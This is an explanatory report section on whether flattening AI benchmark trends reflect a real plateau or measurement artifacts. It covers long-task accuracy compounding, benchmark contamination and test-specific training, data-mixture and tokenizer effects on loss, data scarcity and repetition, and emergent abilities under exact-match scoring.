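### Small gains on short tasks, large gains on long ones

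Longer tasks are another way out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that a tiny improvement on short tasks can greatly extend the length of task that a model can finish. Suppose a task has many steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing H steps is p multiplied by itself H times. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for H gives

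H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of one half, ln(s) is −0.693. If p is 99%, ln(p) is −0.01005, and H is about 69 steps. If p is 99.9%, ln(p) is −0.0010005, and H is about 693.

| Accuracy per step | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |

When a model's accuracy on single steps rises from 99% to 99.9%, a single-step test shows a gain of less than one point, which is easy to lose in sampling error. But the error rate has fallen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, so the model can complete tasks about ten times as long. Halving the error rate roughly doubles that length, so task length can keep doubling while accuracy per step improves by ever smaller amounts. Sinha and colleagues point out that this would fit METR's finding, at the time, that the length of software tasks leading models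 complete half the time was doubling every seven months.

The logistic curve gives the same result. Near the top, one more unit of ability cuts the error rate by a factor of about 2.7. The unit that raised a score from 95% to 98% would therefore lengthen the task from 14 steps to about 36. But because steady growth in ability produces both a flattening score and an exponential rise in task length, that rise isn't evidence that ability is accelerating.

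Sinha and colleagues tested the effect with an artificial task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a number to each five-letter word in it. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They used seven open models from two families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

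All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, so a single-turn benchmark would have been saturated and shown almost no benefit from larger models. Over many turns, the larger models kept the total correct for much longer. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that this benefit was shrinking, but they declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from any one family.

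They also measured how many additions leading reasoning models of 2025 could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, Grok 4 did 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 all scored between 84% and 88%, according to figures collected by Akhtar and colleagues. The long task shows large differences between models that score almost the same on the short test, but addition is a very narrow skill and is weak evidence of which model is better overall.

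The formula is much less reliable than these measurements because it assumes that every step has the same chance of success, regardless of what happened before. In the experiment, accuracy fell as the task went on. Even the best of the seven open models dropped below a 50% chance of a correct total within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns. A limit of 15 turns corresponds to an average accuracy of only about 95%. With first-turn accuracy as its input, the formula would have greatly overestimated how many turns the models could handle.

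To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so the length of the text was part of the problem. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which means that one mistake makes the next more likely. Very large models coped well with the length but still did worse after seeing their own errors. Seeing their own errors did not have this effect on reasoning models from the Qwen3 family, possibly because they worked out each turn afresh.

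Errors can also depend on each other in ways that make the formula underestimate a model's success rate. A model that corrects its mistakes can finish a task that the formula would treat as failed. Uneven difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose a model is 99.8% accurate per step on half of its tasks and 98.2% accurate on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 99%, but it completes 96-step tasks half the time, while the formula predicts that success rate for 69-step tasks.

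## How do leaked questions and training for the test distort the trend?

Leaked test questions and training for a particular type of test can each hide or exaggerate progress, depending on which models they help most.

### Copies, near-copies and practice

The simplest form of contamination is exact leakage, where the training data contain a test question word for word. Most benchmarks are public and much pretraining text comes from the web, so this easily happens by accident.

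Leaked questions are harder to find when they are paraphrased. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question, however different the wording. One of the short programming exercises in the MBPP benchmark is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data of Olmo 3, an open model, include a function that does the same thing with different code.

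Developers can train a model for a test without using leaked questions. They may add question-and-answer text to the pretraining data, or pick the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares this to altitude training, which helped some runners at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and does not treat it as cheating.

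Leakage can be very common. Spiesberger and colleagues searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data. In one post-training dataset, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results. (The Olmo team has since fixed this.) They also found semantic duplicates of every MBPP problem and of about 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a test of competition programming. Developers' usual filters mainly detect runs of identical text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Olmo 3 may well be typical, but few other developers let outsiders search their data.

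### How leakage bends a trend

Suppose a model could solve a share p of a test's questions unaided, and a share ℓ of the questions leaked. If the leak lets the model answer a share q of the leaked questions that it would otherwise have missed, its expected score is

score = p + ℓ · q · (1 − p)

This assumes that the leaked questions are as hard as the rest. The table compares an older model that can solve 60% of the questions with a newer one that can solve 76%. Forty percent of the questions leak to one or both models, and a model always gets the questions leaked to it right (q = 1).

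| Who saw the leaked questions | Older model | Newer model | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 60% | 76% | 16 points |
| Only the older model | 76% | 76% | 0 points |
| Both models | 76% | 85.6% | 9.6 points |
| Only the newer model | 60% | 85.6% | 25.6 points |

If only the older model saw the leaked questions, the result is a false plateau. Researchers who know which questions leaked can correct it by scoring both models only on the 60% that did not leak. The older model then scores 60% and the newer one 76%, so the flat trend becomes a 16-point rise. The correction also makes the scores less precise, because it shrinks a 500-question test to 300 questions. A 16-point rise is still more than four standard errors, but a true gain of 5 points would be too small to distinguish from noise.

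Equal leakage also hides part of the gain, because a stronger model has fewer mistakes for the leak to fix.

It is hard to predict whether leakage will help an older or a newer model more. It often favours newer models, because a model finished before a test came out can't have trained on it, and copies and discussion of a public test accumulate over the years. But the older model can gain more if the newer model's developer filters the data better.

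In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured some of these effects by adding between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test with 5,000 competition problems, to the pretraining data of small models. Up to about 10 copies hardly changed the scores, while about 100 copies pushed them close to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, which would favour newer models, but further training on fresh text weakened the effect, which would favour older ones. The models had at most 344 million parameters, so the exact numbers of copies probably don't apply to frontier models.

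Leaked questions can distort loss too. A single copy of the test in the training data brought most models' loss on that test below the estimated irreducible loss for clean data, which is why the reported copying in OpenAI's held-out code matters.

Dropping the leaked questions from a test may not remove the whole boost to the score. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, its accuracy rose from 66% to 86–88% on both that half and the other. It did not improve on a related test, but this is weak evidence that the gain is limited to MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the related test before the fine-tuning. The training examples included reasoning written by a stronger model, so some of the gain may come from practice with this type of puzzle.

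They then mixed duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data at the rate they had estimated for real training data, 4 per 10,000 examples for each test question. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen questions than the same models fine-tuned on clean data. That is still a large share of duplicates, since 125 questions duplicated at that rate make up 5% of the data. Schaeffer and colleagues found no such benefit in their small models, whose gains disappeared when the problems were reworded or given new numbers.

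### A fresh copy of a popular test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement of leakage. It tested models on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote to imitate GSM8K, without help from any language model. If a model did much worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, it had probably learned something specific to GSM8K.

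Comparing the two tests only works if they are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new test may be slightly easier. Two models from before GSM8K's publication also did about equally well on both tests.

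The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k. Almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse on it, regardless of size. Frontier models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could do more than recite answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability also tended to have larger drops, as they would if they had memorised some of it. But this relationship explained only about 36% of the variation in the models' ranking, so leaked text probably accounts for only part of the drops.

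Zhang and colleagues suggest that the frontier models may have done so well because their developers filtered the data more carefully, or because the models were good enough at arithmetic that leaked answers made no difference. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula above supports this explanation, since a model that can solve 95% of the problems unaided can gain at most 5 points from a leak. The result is therefore reassuring about frontier models on easy arithmetic in 2024, but it is weak evidence about tests that are still hard for them.

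### Leakage in coding tests

Coding tests are especially prone to leaks because many use public software projects whose solutions are online. To test how much of SWE-bench Verified models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's ID. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix.

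A model that remembers a fix might have been able to write it anyway, so these tests don't show how much the scores are inflated. To estimate the inflation, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, reworded each problem, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug, without changing what the program did. An agent that relied on skill alone should have done about as well on the altered version as on the original.

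| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points |

The new names caused most of the drop, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points on their own in the three models tested that way. Rewording the problem lowered scores by 2 points at most. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5.1 on the original tasks and slightly lower on the disguised ones, though both differences are within sampling error.

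The disguise may also have made the code harder to understand, even for a programmer who had never seen the original. For example, it could turn a class called "QuerySet" into "LedgerSuite". Chen and colleagues tested this on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. But a drop in the same proportion as on the old tasks would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The drops in the table are therefore best read as upper estimates of the effect of familiarity.

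Public tests also seem to inflate open models' scores. *How far behind are open models* compares the dates on which open and closed models first reached the same scores on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Leaked questions and training for the test would explain this difference, but for some private benchmarks, open models were accessed through outside services that may have made them perform worse.

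### The same practice for every model

Filtering out leaked questions does nothing about practice, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model more of it. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted their scores with

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and cₑ is the value of log C at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy at equal compute.

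The newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests, which is not statistically significant. The newer models had also raised the best score available at each level of compute, but after the fine-tuning that improvement was a fifth to a sixth as large.

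Researchers also reproduced the effect deliberately by training copies of the older models for the tests. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. Training both groups for the tests removed these gaps.

The format of the questions explains much of the lead on MMLU, which lists the possible answers and asks the model to pick one. When the researchers instead measured which answer the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question, the newer models' lead almost disappeared. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use this second method, the newer models had no lead until the researchers switched to MMLU's format, which gave them leads of 12.0 and 11.4 points respectively. Memorising the questions would probably have helped the models in both formats.

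Equal practice also made seemingly sudden jumps in ability look more gradual. Among the older models, MMLU scores stayed near chance up to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of pretraining compute and then rose. After 64,000 practice examples, the rise began at about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a straight line against log compute explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. Smaller models evidently had some of the knowledge before the practice but couldn't use it to answer questions in this format.

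After equal practice, scores still rose with compute, and more regularly than before, so none of this means that scaling had stopped working. But practice can create a false plateau later. Once developers have trained their models thoroughly for a type of test, they can't get the same gain again, so the trend will flatten even if each increase in compute improves scores as much as before.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with several reasoning models fine-tuned from it, whose reported scores were 27 points higher on average. They gave every model, including the base model, reinforcement learning practice on one solved example and then on the test questions without their answers. On the test questions, they rewarded whichever answer the model itself gave most often. The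 gap almost vanished, although models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel take this to mean that the base model could already reason about as well as the others. The practice may instead have taught it what the fine-tuned models had learned earlier.

### What the remedies cost

Questions written after a model's release are the most direct protection against leakage. They go out of date with each new release, and Chen and colleagues note that such collections are small and cover a limited range of problems. To measure a trend, the new questions must also be as hard as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues needed several rounds of checks to achieve this for GSM1k, and kept 1,205 of 2,108 draft problems.

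Private tests last longer, although they saturate about as often as public ones. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) keeps 76 of its 100 newly written programming tasks private and compares its tasks with 93 public datasets. Private questions can still leak, because testing a closed model means sending them to its developer. Zhang and colleagues held back a few extra problems in case GSM1k leaked this way.

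Researchers can reuse an old test by rewriting its questions, but the rewritten test is more expensive to run. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash processed about three and a half times as much input text per disguised task.

Developers can check for leakage directly because they have the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similarity in meaning. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three SWE-bench tests for signs of memorisation and left out the suspect problems when it reported Claude Opus 4.7's main scores. This makes that model's scores more trustworthy, but a trend across models is reliable only if the older models' scores leave out the same problems.

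Equal practice takes little compute compared with pretraining, but the choice of practice material matters. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from different collections, its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points. With their own method, which needed only one solved example, the score varied by less than 1 point. Both approaches change the model's parameters, so outsiders can't apply them in this form to closed models, and most models in the plateau debate are closed.

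## Can a change in training data look like a plateau?

Leaked test questions and practice material in the training data distort test scores, but other changes to the data also affect the loss. Models trained on different text follow different scaling curves, so a newer model can seem to fall short of a trend that doesn't apply to it. A shortage of text is harder to classify, because extra compute then does improve the model less than it did before.

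### Each data mixture has its own curve

The constants in a scaling law depend on the mixture of web pages, code, books and other text used to train the models it was fitted to. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes a switch in training data to the web collection C4. The same kind of curve still fitted the scores on eight benchmarks, but the researchers had to refit its constants, and the new models did no better than chance on code and mathematics.

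A survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), describes two ways to include the data mixture in the formula. In the additive law, the mixture can change only the loss floor. In the joint law, it can also change the other constants, including the exponents, so extra data or parameters can bring larger gains with one mixture than with another.

The fitted floor can move with the training data because it includes avoidable mistakes as well as the unpredictability of the held-out text. For example, a model trained on unlimited web pages would still make avoidable mistakes on code.

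In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found that the data mixture can change the slope a lot. They compared 52 open models with up to 20 billion parameters. On the HumanEval programming test, model size and total training tokens explained 41% of the variation between models, and adding the mixture raised this to 92%. The exponent of the data term was 0.45 with one full mixture and 0.18 when the code was removed. With the lower exponent, ten times as much data would remove 34% of the data term instead of 65%, which would look like a plateau to anyone who tracked only programming. Most of the 52 models also differ in other ways, so the comparison across all of them shows only an association.

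The choice of held-out text matters just as much. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained two 22-billion-parameter models with 10²² FLOP each. The first was trained on ordinary educational web pages. The second was trained on data that included 32% text rewritten by a language model. On C4 the two were almost equal, at 0.827 and 0.828 bits per byte, but on programming text the second did much better, at 0.694 compared with 1.106. A developer who measured loss only on C4 would have concluded that the second model was no better.

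The conclusion depends on the held-out text, as it did in the HellaSwag comparison by Lourie and colleagues, so researchers need to test all the models on the same text, preferably of several kinds.

### Converting loss to bits per byte

Losses are not comparable between two models that use different tokenizers, even on the same held-out text. Loss is an average per token, and a tokenizer with longer tokens splits the text into fewer of them, so each token carries more information and is harder to predict.

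The usual remedy is to divide by bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter normally takes one byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × (loss per token / ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts natural logarithms to bits. Suppose two models read the same million bytes of text:

| | Older model | Newer model |
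|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Loss per token | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| Bits per byte | 0.721 | 0.692 |

The newer model's loss per token is 20% higher, but it predicts the text 4% better. If it had only matched the older model, its loss per token would have been 2.50. A change of tokenizer can therefore hide progress or even make it look like a decline.

It can also make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) considers a model tested on a script it has never seen. The tokenizer breaks the text into very small pieces, down to single bytes. This spreads the total loss over more tokens, so perplexity falls even though the model has learned nothing about the language.

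Outsiders can do the conversion only if they know how many tokens the developer's tokenizer produced on that text, and companies seldom publish that count. This is why a possible tokenizer change in OpenAI's loss series matters.

Bits per byte is much better than loss per token, but it is not perfectly neutral. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested it on untrained models that give every token the same probability. These models have learned nothing, so they should all score the same on a neutral measure. But two of them, using different tokenizers with vocabularies of about 200,000 tokens each, differed by 0.88 bits per byte.

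That gap probably doesn't carry over unchanged to trained models, whose predictions are far from uniform. But Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared models that other researchers had trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. Bits per byte was only weakly related to test scores, and the strongest correlation was −0.30. So a small difference in bits per byte between models with different tokenizers is poor evidence of progress or of a plateau.

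### When fresh text runs out

Developers have so far increased training text along with compute. According to Kim and colleagues, pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by only 3%. With the best split between parameters and data, four times the compute requires about twice as many tokens.

Researchers still cite *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) for when language models will run out of new text to train on. The paper puts the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition, and projects that models will use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

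The date could be earlier if developers train relatively small models on a lot of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a single run would need about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP to use 300 trillion tokens. At 600 tokens per parameter, it would need about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) takes the 600-token ratio from DeepSeek V4 and cites an estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest pretraining runs.

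The simplest response is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) with more than 400 models. Their largest, with 8.7 billion parameters, made four passes over 44 billion tokens and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model after one pass over 178 billion. They summarised the results with a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect:

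effective data = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. The constant of about 15 comes from their fit.

| Passes over the text | Effective data, as a multiple of U |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 44 | 15.1 |
| No limit | 16.0 |

Four passes over the same text help nearly as much as one pass over four times as much fresh text, but no number of passes helps more than 16 times as much fresh text would. The formula is also too optimistic about many passes, because its predicted loss never rises, while some real runs got worse. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that each further pass does more damage than the last, compared with training on fresh text.

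Newer measurements suggest that four passes is not a universal limit. Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about four or five passes in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten in runs with 300. With the amount of unique text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

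The training recipe also affects how much a model can learn from limited text. Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens but unlimited compute. With a standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much of this apparent plateau came from setting weight decay too low. Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero, which discourages memorisation. The best value for their largest models was over 30 times the usual one, and with good settings the loss fell steadily as models grew.

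They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling, which lowered the loss further.

| Recipe | Best loss with 200 million tokens | Estimated data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with tuned size and number of passes | 3.75 | – |
| Stronger weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Stronger weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

A data saving of 5.17 times means the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the same loss. The two lower losses are extrapolations to unlimited model size. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, made up of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, had a data saving of 3.75 times. Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, but training one 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement.

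These experiments used at most 1.6 billion tokens, thousands of times fewer than a frontier run, but they show that a developer can mistake an unsuitable training recipe for a shortage of text.

### Better text at the same compute

Developers can also improve the text they have. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a small model that extracts the main content of a web page, then keeps, edits, rewrites or deletes it. They cleaned the same 18 million web pages in different ways and trained models of the same size on the same number of tokens. The table gives average scores on 22 tasks, where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect.

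| Training text | Unique tokens | 400 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 17.7 billion | 13.3 | 22.5 | 28.0 |
| Filtered with C4's rules | 5.1 billion | 13.7 | 21.4 | 24.1 |
| Cleaned by ReScraper | 7.4 billion | 15.3 | 27.3 | 31.8 |

ReScraper's text beat raw text by 2.0, 4.8 and 3.8 points. Its advantage over the best competing method at each size stayed between 3.8% and 4.7% of the score.

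The C4 rules helped the smallest model slightly and hurt the others. Between the two larger sizes, the score rose by only 2.7 points, compared with 5.5 for raw text. The largest model trained on the filtered text about 11 times over, which probably contributed to the smaller rise. But another set of rules left almost as little text and the score still rose by 4.9 points, so repetition can't fully explain the difference.

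Rewriting training text has also produced large gains. In the comparison by Roberts and colleagues, average loss over 16 kinds of held-out text fell from 1.061 bits per byte with natural text alone to 0.983 with 32% rewritten text. Generating the rewrites adds less than 2% to the training compute. However, the model that generated them was trained with about ten times as much compute and on better code and mathematics. Programming text accounts for a third of the average improvement, so part of the gain probably comes from knowledge passed on from that model.

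Why do such gains usually shift the curve without making it steeper? Suppose each token of better text teaches as much as k tokens of the old text. The data term in the scaling law changes from B/D^b to

B/(kD)^b = (B/k^b)/D^b

Only the constant in front changes, not the exponent b, so adding more data still helps at the old rate, but from a lower starting point.

This one-time gain can make the next model look disappointing. By the 2022 formula, text that is twice as good (k = 2) lowers the loss as much as doubling compute. If a developer trains models with 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP and switches to the better text for the second and third, the reducible loss falls by 37% and then by 30%. The 30% drop is the normal gain from ten times the compute, but it would look like a slowdown to anyone who took 37% as the trend.

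Several measurements are consistent with this. Kim and colleagues found nearly equal data exponents, between 0.23 and 0.24, for the three recipes they compared, which implies the same data saving at every scale. Yamaguchi and colleagues briefly trained models on artificial bracket sequences before the normal text, which raised average scores by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. Separate fits in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) gave the lowest floor for a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web pages.

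There are exceptions in both directions. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), machine-written text lowered the loss by at least 0.06 more in a 1.5-billion-parameter model than in a 300-million-parameter one. Strict filtering can help less at larger scales because it leaves less text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) predicts that the best shares to keep at 10²³ FLOP are the top 10% of one web collection and the top 30% of another, and that both shares grow with compute.

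Mohri and colleagues removed the filters altogether. On a sample of 670 million tokens, unfiltered web text gave the worst results at low compute but the best at high compute if the model had at least 330 million parameters. They estimate that at around 10³⁰ FLOP, using an entire 240-trillion-token web crawl would beat using one standard filter. This is a very long extrapolation, since their largest sample had 10 billion tokens. But a developer who kept a strict filter as compute grew could eventually see gains fade because of the filter.

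### Does a shortage of good text count as a plateau?

The 2022 formula shows what a data shortage would look like. In this table, a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data up to 10²⁴ FLOP, which requires about 4 trillion tokens. Beyond that, the developer has no more text, so all additional compute goes into training a larger model for one pass over the same text.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss with enough fresh text | Reducible loss with no new text | Reduction from the last tenfold, no new text |
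|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.221 | 0.221 | – |
| 10²⁵ | 0.155 | 0.167 | 25% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.109 | 0.142 | 15% |
| 10²⁷ | 0.077 | 0.131 | 8% |

The reduction shrinks from its usual 30%, and the loss approaches a new floor that the data term sets 0.121 above the old one.

One view is that this is a true plateau, because the old returns to compute held only while the amount of training text grew too. A company that spends ten times as much and gets half the expected gain has a real problem that repeating the training run won't fix.

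On the other view, scaling has not failed, because the law predicted this result exactly. The gains would return if the developer found more text.

The first view is right about returns to compute, and the second is right about the cause. But a shortage of fresh text should count as a plateau only after developers have tried remedies that use more compute, such as more passes, stronger weight decay and rewriting. Roberts and colleagues tested rewriting with 5 billion tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on the natural text got worse beyond three passes. Using rewrites from a model of the same size, pretrained on the same text, gave a lower loss than the best run on natural text alone.

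To find the cause of a shortfall, researchers can hold the data fixed and vary compute, then hold compute fixed and vary the data. Muennighoff and colleagues did both in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They found that with 100 million unique tokens, loss kept falling until the models had 20 to 60 times the usual number of parameters and passes, and then rose. Chai and Xiong saw loss start to rise after only about five passes over 500 million tokens, so the point where this happens depends heavily on the set-up. Fading gains on fixed data show only that more compute has stopped helping with that text and that recipe.

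The reverse experiment keeps the model size and number of training tokens the same but replaces repeated text with fresh text. If the loss falls back to the expected curve, the cause was a shortage of data. If the loss hardly changes, the developer has to look for a fault in the recipe or accept that returns to scale have fallen. The 0.5% difference after four passes is an example of a shortage that barely mattered, equal by the 2022 formula to about 6% of the gain from the last tenfold increase in compute at that scale.

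At the frontier, a developer can't add text that doesn't exist, but can withhold some from smaller models to create the same shortage. Chai and Xiong found that the cost of repetition depended mainly on one quantity:

z = (number of passes − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

In their models, which had 23 million to 361 million parameters, repeating text raised the loss by about 0.020 × z^1.07 bits per byte. For a trillion-parameter model trained for four passes over 30 trillion tokens, z is 0.1 and the predicted increase is 0.0017 bits per byte. At four bytes per token, that is about 0.005 nats per token, roughly a tenth of the gain the 2022 formula predicts from raising compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. This prediction extends far beyond the models they tested, but if it is even roughly right, repeating text four times would not explain a large shortfall.

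## Are sudden jumps in ability real or produced by the metric?

A test score can stay flat while the loss falls exactly as forecast. On some tests, every small model scores near chance, and then scores rise sharply within a narrow range of scale. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real. If they are, a flat score may precede a rise. If the jumps come from the scoring method, the flat stretch probably does too, and a better measure would have shown progress all along. Either way, a flat score alone is weak evidence of a plateau.

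### The evidence for jumps

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' trend. On a chart, scores stay near chance up to some scale and then rise well above it. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

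| Test | Model family | Training compute at which the ability appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (word meanings) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how a flat score can be mistaken for a design problem when the model needs more scale. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested trying a different architecture at a similar size. Chinchilla, trained with somewhat more compute, also scored at chance. Google then trained PaLM with roughly ten times GPT-3's compute and no such change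 of architecture, and it scored above chance.

Nothing guarantees such a rise, though. Even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models scored no better than chance on dozens of the more than 200 tests in BIG-Bench. Wei and colleagues accept that some abilities may never appear.

The scale at which an ability appears also depends on how the model is built and trained. On 14 BIG-Bench tests, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, but a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters and less training compute did better. Better data may explain this, but nobody has tested each difference between the models separately.

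Wei and colleagues also found that the loss on the correct answers to six BIG-Bench tests improved even among small models whose scores were flat. They noted that all-or-nothing scoring of long answers could hide small improvements, but considered this at best an incomplete explanation for the sudden jumps, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single choice.

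### How exact-match scoring can produce a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring explains much more than that. Suppose a model has a loss of ℓ on each token of an answer. It then gives each correct token a probability of

p = e^(−ℓ)

Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token is right. If the answer has n tokens and mistakes are independent, then

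exact match = pⁿ

expected number of wrong tokens = n(1 − p)

This is the same multiplication that links accuracy per step to the length of task a model can finish. For an answer of ten tokens, it gives:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.357 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.1 | 90% |

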